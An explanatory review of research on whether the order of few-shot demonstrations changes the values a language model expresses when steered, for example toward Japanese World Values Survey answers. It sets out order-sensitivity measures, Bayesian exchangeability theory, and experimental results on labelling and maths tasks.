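# Does the Order of Examples Matter When Steering a Language Model's Values?

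## How examples in a prompt steer a model's values

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets billions of numbers inside it called weights. The model takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The answer therefore depends on the weights, the text so far and some chance in picking the tokens.

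A model's values can be steered through its weights or through its prompt. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, and so affects every later answer. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts one or more demonstrations (example inputs with the desired answers) in the prompt, and the model's output adapts to them for as long as they stay in the text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, define in-context learning as performing a task by conditioning on examples in the input, without gradient updates (the small corrections to the weights that make up training). A prompt with a handful of demonstrations is few-shot, one with dozens or hundreds is many-shot, and one with none is zero-shot.

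Developers mostly use demonstrations for tasks unrelated to values, such as showing a model four news articles labelled by topic so that it will label a fifth. But demonstrations can also set the opinions a model expresses. Value steering means getting a model to answer according to a chosen set of values, such as those of a country's population. Persona steering means getting it to answer as a chosen character or personality would. In either case, the developer has to put the demonstrations in some order, and the values in question usually give no reason to prefer one. Researchers have known for some years that reordering demonstrations can change a model's answers on tasks like labelling news, but far fewer have checked whether it changes the values a model expresses.

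### A complete value-steering prompt

The World Values Survey is a long-running social science project that asks people in dozens of countries about topics such as family, work, politics and religion. *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) uses fill-in statements based on the survey's questions, each with two possible completions. To steer a model towards a country's values, it places five statements completed with that country's majority answers before an open one. The prompt below follows that pattern for Japan, using answers from the country's 2019 results as summarised in Dentsu Group's *Dentsu Institute and Doshisha University Announce 9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021).

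```
Fill each gap with one of the two options in brackets.

Family is _ in my life. [unimportant / important] → important
I _ that work should always come first, even if it
    means less spare time. [agree / disagree] → disagree
I have _ in the press. [confidence / no confidence] → confidence
Politics is _ in my life. [important / unimportant] → important
Between freedom and security, _ matters more.
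    [freedom / security] → security
Between freedom and equality, _ matters more.
    [equality / freedom] →
```

The model has to supply the last word. In the survey, 57.2% of Japanese respondents chose freedom and 34.2% chose equality, so the steering has worked on this question if the model answers "freedom".

The prompt never names Japan or shows how large each majority was. Family was important to 99.0% of respondents, while only 59.2% disagreed that work should always come first, yet the two demonstrations look equally firm in the prompt. The fifth demonstration ranks freedom below security, and a model that simply carried over freedom's low rank would get the open statement wrong. This may matter more when the demonstration comes directly before the open statement than when it comes first. The survey gives no basis for choosing its position. The five demonstrations can be arranged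 in 5! = 120 orders, and all 120 prompts report the same facts about the same country.

Choosing the answer to show in a demonstration takes some judgement, since many survey questions use a scale. Choenni and Shutova split ten-point scales in the middle, so that 1 to 5 counts as one answer and 6 to 10 as the other. IHSN's *Justifiable* (2023), a page from the International Household Survey Network's catalogue, gives raw Japanese counts on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Of 1,353 respondents, 736 chose the upper half of the scale and 482 the lower, including 240 who chose exactly 5. Any reasonable dividing point would give the same majority. On the death penalty in Britain, however, King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* (2023) reports that 21% of the public think it justifiable and another 35% think it potentially so. The British demonstration would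 therefore read "justifiable" or "not justifiable" depending on how the person writing the prompt counts that 35%.

### Showing values and describing them

A shorter alternative would have been to tell the model to answer as a typical person in Japan. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) use both methods. In one condition, they instruct the model to respond as a typical member of a group. In the other, they include up to five further survey questions with the group's actual answers, given as full distributions to distinguish a 59% majority from a 99% one. They use "persona steering" only for the instruction, but the wider sense given above is more useful because examples can also convey a persona.

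Descriptions vary considerably in detail. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes simulated American survey respondents by age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. *Beyond Helpfulness and Harmlessness* (Choi and Li, 2024) uses personas based on personality traits and attitudes, such as agreeableness. One of its prompts only names the persona and asks the model to assume it, while another adds a one-sentence description that the model wrote beforehand. Its example-based prompts leave the persona unnamed and list statements with the reaction that fits it. For agreeableness, a statement about treating others with kindness and respect is paired with a yes.

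The two routes can overlap. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) turns survey answers into one-sentence descriptions, each starting with "You" in one version, and combines them into a persona. The persona is a description, but it is built from survey answers, as the sample prompt is, and its sentences must also be put in some order.

A description is shorter than a set of examples, but one reason to use examples is that they are easier to set up than fine-tuning. Five lines of text take almost no computing time, and switching from Japan to Romania only requires replacing five answers, whereas fine-tuning requires separate trained weights for every persona. Fine-tuning can still be quick for small models. Choi and Li fine-tune a persona version of one in less than a minute on a single graphics card. But examples also work on models whose weights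 the user cannot change, including the many leading models whose developers do not release them.

The better reason for using examples is that values are often hard to put into words. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants emails written in their own style. The model needs either samples of the user's writing or an in-depth description, and most people have the samples but could not write the description. Similarly, a country's survey answers exist, but a paragraph that captured them would be long and open to dispute. A shorter description, such as "a typical person in Japan", leaves the model to rely on whatever its training text contained about Japan.

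Sorensen and colleagues also distinguish between drawing out an ability that a model already has, which demonstrations often do, and in-context steerability, their term for how well a model takes on a perspective or pattern given in its prompt. If the task is to say whether a film review is positive, the review settles the right answer, and the examples mostly clarify what the user is asking for. But many answers to "freedom or equality?" are possible, so the model has to use the demonstrations to work out whose answer the user wants, despite any leaning from its training. An order effect found on film reviews may therefore be larger or smaller for values, and we cannot tell which without testing it.

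### Four kinds of order

Papers on "order effects" in language models study at least four different arrangements, and it is easy to cite a finding about one as if it concerned another.

Demonstration order is the sequence of the five completed lines in the sample prompt. Order sensitivity is how much the output changes when the same demonstrations change places. A closely related property, selection sensitivity, is how much the output changes when different demonstrations replace the originals and the order stays fixed.

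Option order is the order of the possible answers within one question, such as "[equality / freedom]" or "[freedom / equality]". A model that tends to choose the first option will seem to value equality in one version and freedom in the other. Choenni and Shutova choose at random which option to show first for this reason. Even a zero-shot prompt can have an option order, so an effect of option order can show up in a test that contains no demonstrations.

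Question order matters when a researcher asks the model a whole questionnaire in one conversation. By the time the model reaches question twenty, its nineteen earlier answers are part of the text and work much like demonstrations. But the model wrote them itself, so an odd early answer can lead to similar ones later. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting a fresh prompt for every question.

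The last kind is the position of the whole block of demonstrations. Chat models usually take a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator sets, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, keep the demonstrations and their order fixed and move the block between four positions: the start of the system prompt, its end, the start of the user's message, and the end of that message, after the question.

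The demonstrations in the sample prompt can go in 120 orders, and each of its six statements can list its two options in either order, which gives 120 × 64 = 7,680 versions. The block of demonstrations can also go in four places, which makes 30,720 versions with the same content. No experiment runs them all, so every published figure on the effect of order comes from a sample of the possible versions.

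### Two measures of the effect

A researcher can measure order sensitivity by asking the model the same questions under several orders of the same demonstrations, scoring each order, and taking the standard deviation of the scores. For value steering, the score can be the share of open questions on which the model gives the target country's majority answer. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If four orders score 70%, 74%, 66% and 70%, the mean is 70%, the squared distances are 0, 16, 16 and 0, and the standard deviation is √8, or about 2.8 percentage points.

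One set of demonstrations may be unusually sensitive to order, so Li and colleagues average over several. If a(i, j) is the score with demonstration set i in order j, order sensitivity is the standard deviation of a(i, j) over all orders j, computed for each set and averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation over the sets, computed for each order and averaged over the orders. The second measure requires "order j" to mean the same thing for sets that share no examples, so Li and colleagues give every set an alphabetical default arrangement (grouped by label where the task has labels) and define each order as a fixed reshuffling of that default.

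A standard deviation of scores can miss changed answers, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. The flip rate avoids this by measuring the share of questions whose answer changes when only the order or format changes. Cobbina and Zhou use a measure of this kind called "prediction change", the share of answers that differ from those given under one default placement of the block. The table below shows why both measures are needed. Its majority answers are real, but the model's answers are invented for illustration. Four of the majority answers are from Dentsu Group, and the one on political leaders is from the raw counts in IHSN's *Men make better political leaders than women do (Q29)* (2023), where 54.4% disagreed.

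| Open statement | Majority in Japan | Model, order A | Model, order B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom or equality matters more | freedom | equality | freedom |
| Confidence in television | confidence | confidence | no confidence |
| Men make better political leaders | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| Work is important in my life | important | unimportant | unimportant |
| Science brings the next generation more opportunities | agree | agree | agree |
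| Score | | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The score is 60% in both orders, so its standard deviation is zero. Two of the five answers changed, a flip rate of 40%.

The flip rate can also overstate the effect of order. If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, answers vary even when the prompt does not. A model that gives "freedom" a 90% chance will switch between "freedom" and another answer in 18% of pairs of runs of the same prompt (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A flip rate for order is therefore hard to interpret without the flip rate for plain repetition, unless the researcher always takes the most probable answer. Choenni and Shutova instead collect ten responses to each prompt and use the percentage that match the majority.

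### What "reliable" could mean

Someone who says that few-shot steering towards Japanese values is reliable may mean that the average stays the same whatever the order of the examples. Low order sensitivity is the right evidence for that claim, which is enough for a researcher who only wants to know how close a simulated population comes to a real one overall.

They may mean that the model gives the same answer to each question in every order of the examples. Anyone who reads or acts on single answers needs this stricter standard. On a fixed set of questions, a flip rate of zero guarantees an unchanged score, but the table shows that answers can flip while the score stays the same. A model unaffected by its demonstrations would pass both tests, so either claim also needs a comparison with the zero-shot answers to establish that the examples changed the model's answers at all.

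Or they may mean that the model also expresses the same values on new questions, including ones that look nothing like a survey. Choenni and Shutova raise this as a limitation of their method. Users tend to ask a chatbot for advice about things like an ageing parent or a job offer, where values come up indirectly, and seldom ask it to fill the gap in a statement about religion. Steering that held in all 120 orders of the sample prompt could still fade when the conversation turned to such topics, and neither of the two measures would detect this, because both are applied to survey statements.

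## Why the order of examples should usually not matter: the theory

An order effect is a fault only if the order should not matter. All 120 orders of the sample prompt contain the same facts about Japan, so it seems they should lead to the same answer. Probability theory makes this intuition precise and shows when it is wrong.

### Inferring a persona from three examples

Suppose a prompt contains three survey answers from one unnamed person, and the model has to predict that person's answer to a fourth question. For simplicity, assume everyone is either persona A, who puts tradition first, or persona B, who puts personal freedom first. One person in five is an A, so the prior odds of A (the odds before any examples) are 1:4.

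Each example changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an A would give this answer divided by the probability that a B would. If 60% of As and 20% of Bs would give it, the ratio is 3. Let the other two examples have ratios of 2, which also favours A, and 0.5, which favours B. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the examples (the posterior odds) are the prior odds times all three ratios:

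```
1/4 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3/4
```

Odds of 3:4 correspond to a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The order in which numbers are multiplied doesn't change their product, so all six orders of the examples give the same probability.

With more personas and more examples, the belief in each persona is proportional to its prior probability times the product of the probabilities of the examples given that persona. This assumes that the examples are independent once the persona is known. Survey answers often aren't, since a person who trusts the press probably trusts television too. But this kind of dependence doesn't make order matter, because the probability that someone trusts both is the same whichever question comes first. Order is evidence about the persona only if one persona is more likely than another to produce the examples in that particular order.

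Now suppose the model gives more weight to examples near the question, raising the three ratios to the powers 0.25, 0.5 and 1 from first to last. In the order 3, 2, 0.5, the odds of A are 1/4 × 3^0.25 × 2^0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.23, so the probability of A is 19%. In the reverse order, it is 47%.

| Order of the likelihood ratios | Probability of A, equal weights | Probability of A, later examples weighted more |
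|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0.5 | 43% | 19% |
| 2, 3, 0.5 | 43% | 20% |
| 3, 0.5, 2 | 43% | 32% |
| 2, 0.5, 3 | 43% | 39% |
| 0.5, 3, 2 | 43% | 42% |
| 0.5, 2, 3 | 43% | 47% |

The weighted figures average 33%, so this model would still be wrong after averaging across orders. Its weights add up to 1.75 instead of 3, which leaves it too close to the prior.

Real models can behave somewhat like this. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave small open models a series of 100 coin flips and compared their running predictions with a Bayesian formula that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a discount factor at each new flip. With a factor of 1, earlier evidence keeps its full weight, and a factor of 0.5 produces the weights in the example. (It would also shrink the prior, which would move the two extreme figures to 44% and 75%.) The best-fitting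 factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its post-trained version, which had been further trained to follow instructions. At those rates, the first of five examples would count 60% as much as the last in the original model, but only 5% as much in the post-trained one. For Mistral-7B, the factor instead rose after post-training, from 0.69 to 0.91.

*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) also found factors below 1 in every model it tested, using dice rolls and normally distributed numbers. But in both experiments the coin, die or mean changed halfway through the series, so favouring recent evidence was partly correct. The fits show that these models can discount old examples, but not whether they would do so with a list of survey answers.

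### The general result

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) proves a general version of the persona calculation. It assumes a process that draws a type of task, then a particular task of that type, and then independent examples of that task. The Bayes predictor, which has the lowest possible average squared error under this process, is permutation-invariant, meaning that it gives the same output for every order of the same examples. As before, order doesn't matter because the examples affect the posterior only through a product.

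They also prove that averaging any predictor's outputs over all orders never increases its expected squared error. If the true value is 1 and a model outputs 0.2 in one order and 0.6 in another, the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. The averaged output, 0.4, has a squared error of 0.36. This is a theoretical reason to average over orders, at least when the order carries no information.

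The title overstates what the paper proves about the language models people use. Permutation invariance is a property of the best possible predictor, the Bayes predictor. The paper bounds how closely a trained network approaches that predictor, but only for a simplified network that averages its examples, so their order cannot affect its output. Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a more realistic network on regression problems, and it came close to the Bayes predictor, but they had removed its positional encoding, the signal that tells a model where each token is in the text.

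Data are "exchangeable" if their joint probability is the same in every order. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are the standard example. A predictor that treats its data as exchangeable must be permutation-invariant. Its prediction is the probability of the examples together with the next answer, divided by the probability of the examples alone, and reordering the examples changes neither probability.

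The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse. Under mild conditions, anyone who treats an endless sequence as exchangeable makes the same predictions as if a hidden quantity, such as a coin's bias, had generated it, with the data independent once that quantity is known. A model that ignored the order of its examples would therefore behave as though it were inferring something like a hidden persona, whatever its internal workings, so supposing there is one assumes less than it seems to.

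### Testing for drift

If order is irrelevant, a model that has seen 50 coin tosses should give the 51st and the 80th the same chance of heads, because they differ only in position. This is the martingale property, which means that the model's predictions should not drift on average as it generates further tosses itself. Researchers can test this consequence of exchangeability without reordering any examples.

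A single new example may still change a prediction. Someone who starts with no view about a coin's bias and sees three heads and two tails should put the chance of another head at 4/7. A head would raise this to 5/8 and a tail would lower it to 4/8. Since the head has a probability of 4/7 and the tail 3/7, the expected new value is (4/7 × 5/8) + (3/7 × 4/8), which is 4/7 again. A toss that the model generates itself adds no information about the coin, so on average the model's prediction should not change.

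*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a drug trial to show why this matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. The trial's design makes the order of patients irrelevant, so the company shouldn't trust a conclusion that depends on whether the model generates patient 51 or patient 100 first.

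Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of GPT-3. The data were coin tosses, draws from a normal distribution, and short patient records in which fever raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%. For the coins and the normal draws, they gave the model 20, 50 or 100 observations and told it that these were independent and identically distributed. The model then continued the series 200 times, each time for half or twice its original length. One statistic compared the averages of the first and second halves of each continuation, and another measured how the generated values varied together. The researchers then ran a true Bayesian model through the same procedure to see how much either statistic would vary by chance.

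On short coin-toss continuations, most models stayed within that range, with GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3 the main exceptions. Failures were more common in longer continuations. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B extended 100 tosses by another thousand, they drifted steadily towards the outcome written as 1. In the main test with normal draws, centred on −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. But GPT-3.5's numbers were not spread out enough. Their variance was about 0.71, and the variance of a Bayesian prediction must be at least 1, the value given in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records. These two models did worst overall and were the only ones that had undergone instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

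Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This is well supported for long continuations, although small errors can accumulate over them. A model with a 1% chance of an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. The test provides only indirect evidence about demonstration order, because it measures drift in what the model generates, not whether the output changes when the order of the examples changes. Failing the test shows that a model does not treat its data as exchangeable, but a model can pass and still be order-sensitive. The models tested all date from 2023 or earlier.

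None of these tasks involve values, but a model that answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation is also adding to a sample it generated itself, and drift would mean that its answers gradually come to describe a different person. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) applies the argument to simulated people in social science and concludes that order dependence makes the generated data less credible when researchers know that the order of observations doesn't matter.

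### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail exact tests of exchangeability, but argue that what matters is how much this worsens the models' predictions. They measure this with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. In base 2, a probability of 50% gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 25% gives a loss of two bits.

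The paper's main theorem splits a model's excess loss over an ideal Bayesian predictor into two parts. One is the excess loss that would remain if the model averaged its predictions over all orders. The other is the additional loss from using a single arbitrary order, which is never negative.

The three-example calculation shows both parts. Suppose every A would answer "yes" to the fourth question and every B "no", so that the model's probability of "yes" is its belief in A. The model that favours later examples then has an average excess loss of 0.075 bits over the six orders. Relying on a single order accounts for 0.046 bits of this. The other 0.029 bits remain after averaging, because the averaged probability is 33% rather than the correct 43%.

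For real models the excess loss was often small. With 256 examples of a random binary sequence, it was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. (Chlon and colleagues first mixed in a 1% share of uniform guessing, to rule out extreme losses.) On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they gave the 7B model eight demonstrations in 16 orders. Averaging the predictions reduced the loss by only about 0.003 bits per question compared with a typical single order. The excess loss was larger when they reordered passages of evidence instead of demonstrations, at 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B, though only 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

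These results offer limited reassurance about few-shot steering, because the models came closest to the Bayesian predictions with hundreds of examples, and value steering often uses about five. On sequences drawn from four possible symbols, the two Qwen models' order-averaged predictions were 0.12 to 0.13 bits from the Bayesian ones after four examples and 0.005 bits after 256.

Predictions can also change a lot between orders even when the average loss is small. Chlon and colleagues prove a limit on how much they can differ for a given loss, but an excess of 0.020 bits still allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points between two orders. The actual differences may be much smaller. But if a model is nearly undecided between "freedom" and "equality", a shift of even a few points can reverse its answer.

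The two papers report mostly consistent findings about the models but use different standards for what counts as good enough. A low average loss may be enough for estimating how a whole population would answer, but it doesn't guarantee that individual answers stay the same when the order of the examples changes.

### When the order should count

The argument for ignoring order fails when the order itself is evidence. Wakayama and Suzuki give two such cases: data that drift within the prompt and inputs chosen adaptively. More generally, they note that dependencies between examples can make even the Bayes predictor depend on order.

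Order should matter when the values being demonstrated drift. If the demonstrations are one person's opinions from 2005 to 2025 and the question is what they think now, the recent ones should count for more, and the unequal weights in the table would be roughly right. Drift is also why a formula with perfect memory described the models so poorly after the coin or die changed.

Corrections are a stronger case of the same thing. A user might give an example favouring the death penalty, and later one saying they have changed their mind. The second replaces the first, so swapping them would reverse the view the user appears to hold now. A method that treats the two as equal evidence could not get this right.

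In the third case, examples are chosen in response to earlier answers, as when an interviewer asks about religion only because of something the person said about family. If the interviewer's choice of question depends only on answers already in the prompt, it is equally probable under every persona and cancels out of the calculation, so the belief about the persona is still the same in any order. The order becomes informative if the interviewer knew something that the prompt leaves out, or if people's answers depend on what they were asked just before.

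*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares an ordered task with an unordered one, using models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers shuffled each participant's earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the prediction changed. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from sets of three. The order of the sets was irrelevant, and the predictions barely changed. In the other, people chose between rewards at different times, and each offer depended on their previous choice. These predictions changed, as the researchers thought they should. The contrast suggests that a model can learn to ignore order in one task but not in another, though sensitivity alone doesn't show that the models used the order correctly.

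Chlon and colleagues found that hiding the order of demonstrations from a model makes its predictions much worse when the order matters. They altered the position signals in Qwen2.5-7B so that every demonstration appeared to be in the same position. On random sequences, this cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21 and made predictions only slightly worse. But on a task where the first demonstration had a special meaning, the log loss rose more than fivefold.

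In some data, order matters only partly. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), a paper on steering models through their prompts, also considers Markov exchangeability, where a sequence's probability depends only on its first item and the transitions between neighbouring items. For example, a respondent's answer may depend partly on the previous one. The sequences "agree, agree, disagree, agree" and "agree, disagree, agree, agree" are then equally probable, because they start with the same answer and contain the same three transitions. "Agree, agree, agree, disagree" contains the same four answers but different transitions, so its probability may differ.

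In steering, order dependence is an error only when the examples are meant as an unordered set. The Japanese prompt is a clear case, since its answers all come from one survey and have no intended order. The order of someone's emails from the past ten years does matter, because it can show how the person changed. An experiment that shuffled the emails and counted every changed answer as a failure would penalise a model for using that information.

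The two prompts can look alike, so a model that gives extra weight to the last survey answer may be treating the list as a history. Adding a sentence that says the order is arbitrary may help, but Falck and colleagues told their models that the data were independent and identically distributed, and many of the models still drifted.

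## Experiments that reorder examples on tasks with right answers

Most of the evidence about example order comes from tasks with right answers, such as labelling film reviews. None of these experiments involved steering a model's values, but they are the best guide to how large an order effect can get and what makes it grow or shrink.

### The 2021 experiments

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021, formally published in 2022), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues arranged four snippets of film reviews, two positive and two negative, in all 24 possible orders. After each arrangement, they had GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, label other reviews as positive or negative. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. With a good order, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights passed 90%, close to models trained on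 more than 60,000 labelled reviews.

The good orders differed from model to model. With one order, the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the 0.8-billion version scored 51.6%. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by score for each model. The rank correlation between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 was only 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Patterns of labels, such as alternating positive and negative, did not carry over from one model to another either. A rule like "always end with a positive example" would therefore have helped some models and hurt others.

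GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews varied less when the model was larger. The standard deviation across orders and example sets was 10.7 percentage points at 2.7 billion weights and 0.6 at 175 billion. On a harder task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the standard deviation was 7.3 points for the large model and 2.9 for the small one. But the small model's accuracy on that task averaged 49%, so it was close to chance whatever the order.

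Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly every input the same label. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a model that always answers "positive" scores 50%.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had described the same instability a few months earlier in *Calibrate Before Use* and traced it to three biases. They tried every order of ten sets of four example reviews on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and found that reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

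Part of the cause was a recency effect. After three positive examples and then one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. The effect also appeared when the model wrote its answers freely. Given four completed facts and asked to complete a fifth, such as where someone was born, the model repeated the examples' answers too often, by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points for the first two and by 14.3 and 16.1 for the last two.

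Zhao and colleagues use the term majority label bias for the general tendency to repeat answers that are common in the prompt. In the same fact-completion test, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four in the prompt, but only 24.7% of the correct answers did. Common token bias comes from the training text. When the model sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories without any examples, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it generally favoured category names that are frequent on the web. Reordering the examples cannot cause common token bias, but when a model already favours a word, a smaller effect from a recent example is enough to make it choose that word.

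These biases mostly shifted the model's dividing line between positive and negative reviews without reducing its ability to tell them apart. With one prompt, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive. When Zhao and colleagues required a 68% probability for "positive" instead of 50%, accuracy rose to 94%. Their remedy, calibration, estimates this shift and corrects for it, but Lu and colleagues still found large differences between orders after calibration.

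If the same biases apply to steering, they should be strongest in prompts where all the demonstrations share one pair of answers. Choi and Li's persona prompts are like this. Each statement gets a yes or a no, so a final "yes" could make another "yes" more likely whatever the next statement says. The sample prompt for Japan is less susceptible because its last demonstration ends in "security", which isn't an option in the open statement.

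### Order compared with choice of examples

GPT-3 is an old model, and the most systematic recent measurement found a much smaller effect. Li and colleagues gave 15 models ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, and scored every combination on 500 test items. They compare selection sensitivity with order sensitivity, each an average standard deviation, as a ratio:

```
r = selection sensitivity / order sensitivity
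  = 2.25 points / 1.97 points
  = 1.14
```

A ratio of 1 means that reordering the examples changes the score as much as replacing them all. At 1.14, the choice of examples matters only slightly more than their order, although researchers have put much more work into choosing examples.

The 39-point gap that Zhao and colleagues found is between the best and worst orders, so it isn't directly comparable with a standard deviation of two points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 24 orders are on average 3.9 standard deviations apart, which here would be about 8 points, still much less than 39.

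A few effects were also far larger than the average. Order sensitivity was 1.4 points or less in about half of the 105 combinations of model and task, but it was 8.8 points when Llama-3.1-8B classified encyclopedia entries. On that task, the model scored 33% with the examples in an average order and 64% with the best of 128 orders. Gemma-3-27B's sensitivity was below one point on five of the seven tasks but 5.3 points on MMLU, so testing it only on those five would have missed the larger effect.

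Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to order. Order sensitivity fell from 2.2 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.2 in the largest, but Llama's 8-billion-parameter model was more sensitive than its 1-billion one. The only GPT-5 model in the experiment was GPT-5-nano, a small version, so the results are limited evidence about the strongest models of the time. Li and colleagues write that GPT-5-nano appears to be the most sensitive to order. It had the lowest ratio, 0.85, but three of the open models had a higher order sensitivity than its 2.3 points.

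| Task | Order (points) | Selection (points) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 2.73 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| News topics (New York Times) | 2.29 | 2.23 | 0.97 |
| News locations (New York Times) | 1.89 | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 2.68 | 3.08 | 1.15 |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 1.72 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.58 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.33 |

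The choice of examples mattered more in the two maths tasks, where the model writes out an answer, than in the five where it picks a label. The design of the experiment may account for some of this. Maths problems have no labels, but in the labelling tasks every set had two examples per label, which Li and colleagues grouped by label before reshuffling. A given reshuffling therefore put the labels in the same sequence in every set. If a sequence is bad because of its last few labels, order sensitivity rises but selection sensitivity does not, because it compares sets with the same sequence.

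Both measures also include some noise. Suppose two orders lead to different verdicts on 50 of the 500 items, and each change is as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one. The two scores will typically differ by √50/500, or 1.4 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1 point. So if a tenth of the verdicts changed with the order, we would see a sensitivity of about one point even if no order were better than any other.

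The best order for one task did no better than an average order on another. Across nine models, the best order for the school maths problems scored 14.5% on competition maths, against 14.8% for an average order. The best order for competition maths scored 40.0% on the school problems, the same as the average. This is not very surprising, because an "order" here is a reshuffling of an alphabetical list, so applying it to different problems preserves nothing about their content. Lu and colleagues' finding that good orders fail to carry over between models is more informative, since they kept the examples the same and changed only the model. Li and colleagues could find near-best orders by trying many on a separate set of labelled questions, but the search has to be repeated for each new task.

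### Whether more examples help

In early experiments, order still mattered as the number of examples grew, even though each example made up a smaller part of the evidence. Lu and colleagues found that adding examples raised GPT-2's accuracy without reliably reducing the differences between orders, and Zhao and colleagues still saw high variance with 16 examples.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, tested how accuracy changes as examples are added in different orders. They drew 20 examples at random, shuffled them 20 times, and measured accuracy after the first example of each shuffle, then after two, and so on up to 20. They repeated this with five draws for each pairing of eight small models and eight language tasks. Averaged over shuffles, accuracy levelled off after about eight examples, which agrees with common advice on how many to use.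 In individual shuffles, however, it kept rising and falling erratically all the way to 20. A user's prompt has only one order, so the average doesn't show how accuracy would change as that user adds examples.

Their results for a single example are also relevant to short steering prompts. Accuracy could be well above or well below what the model achieved with no examples, depending on which example was used.

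Order matters less with hundreds of examples, at least on labelling tasks. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) shuffled the examples and measured the flip rate, the share of predictions that changed. On all five of their labelling tasks, the flip rate with 1,000 examples was less than half the rate with 10. The models were all fairly small, with about seven billion weights.

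Random shuffles of a thousand examples tend to resemble one another, because each spreads the labels fairly evenly through the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues also tried placing all examples with the same label together. This made little difference with few examples, but with 1,169 examples it cut one Llama-2 model's accuracy by 25.7 points on a task with 151 labels. Many-shot prompts are therefore less sensitive to random reordering but can still be very sensitive to systematic ordering. A long steering prompt that listed every statement a group agrees with, followed by every statement it rejects, would group its examples in the same way.

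Order may affect tasks that require reasoning differently. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations that include a worked solution as well as the answer. They measured the standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders, with up to 128 examples. As they added examples, it stayed low on labelling tasks but rose on maths problems and questions about detective stories. They argue that a model learns a procedure step by step from worked solutions, somewhat as a student does from a textbook, so an abrupt change of topic disrupts this learning.

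Their follow-up with a fresh selection of examples gives weaker support for a general rise:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Each figure is a standard deviation in percentage points. The last column uses 128 examples for number theory and 90 for geometry. Only the Qwen2.5 figures rise steadily across the row. Each figure comes from just five orders, so one standard deviation has to be about three times another before the difference is unlikely to be chance, and no row changes that much from first to last. The safer conclusion is that adding worked solutions did not make order matter less, whereas adding labelled examples did.

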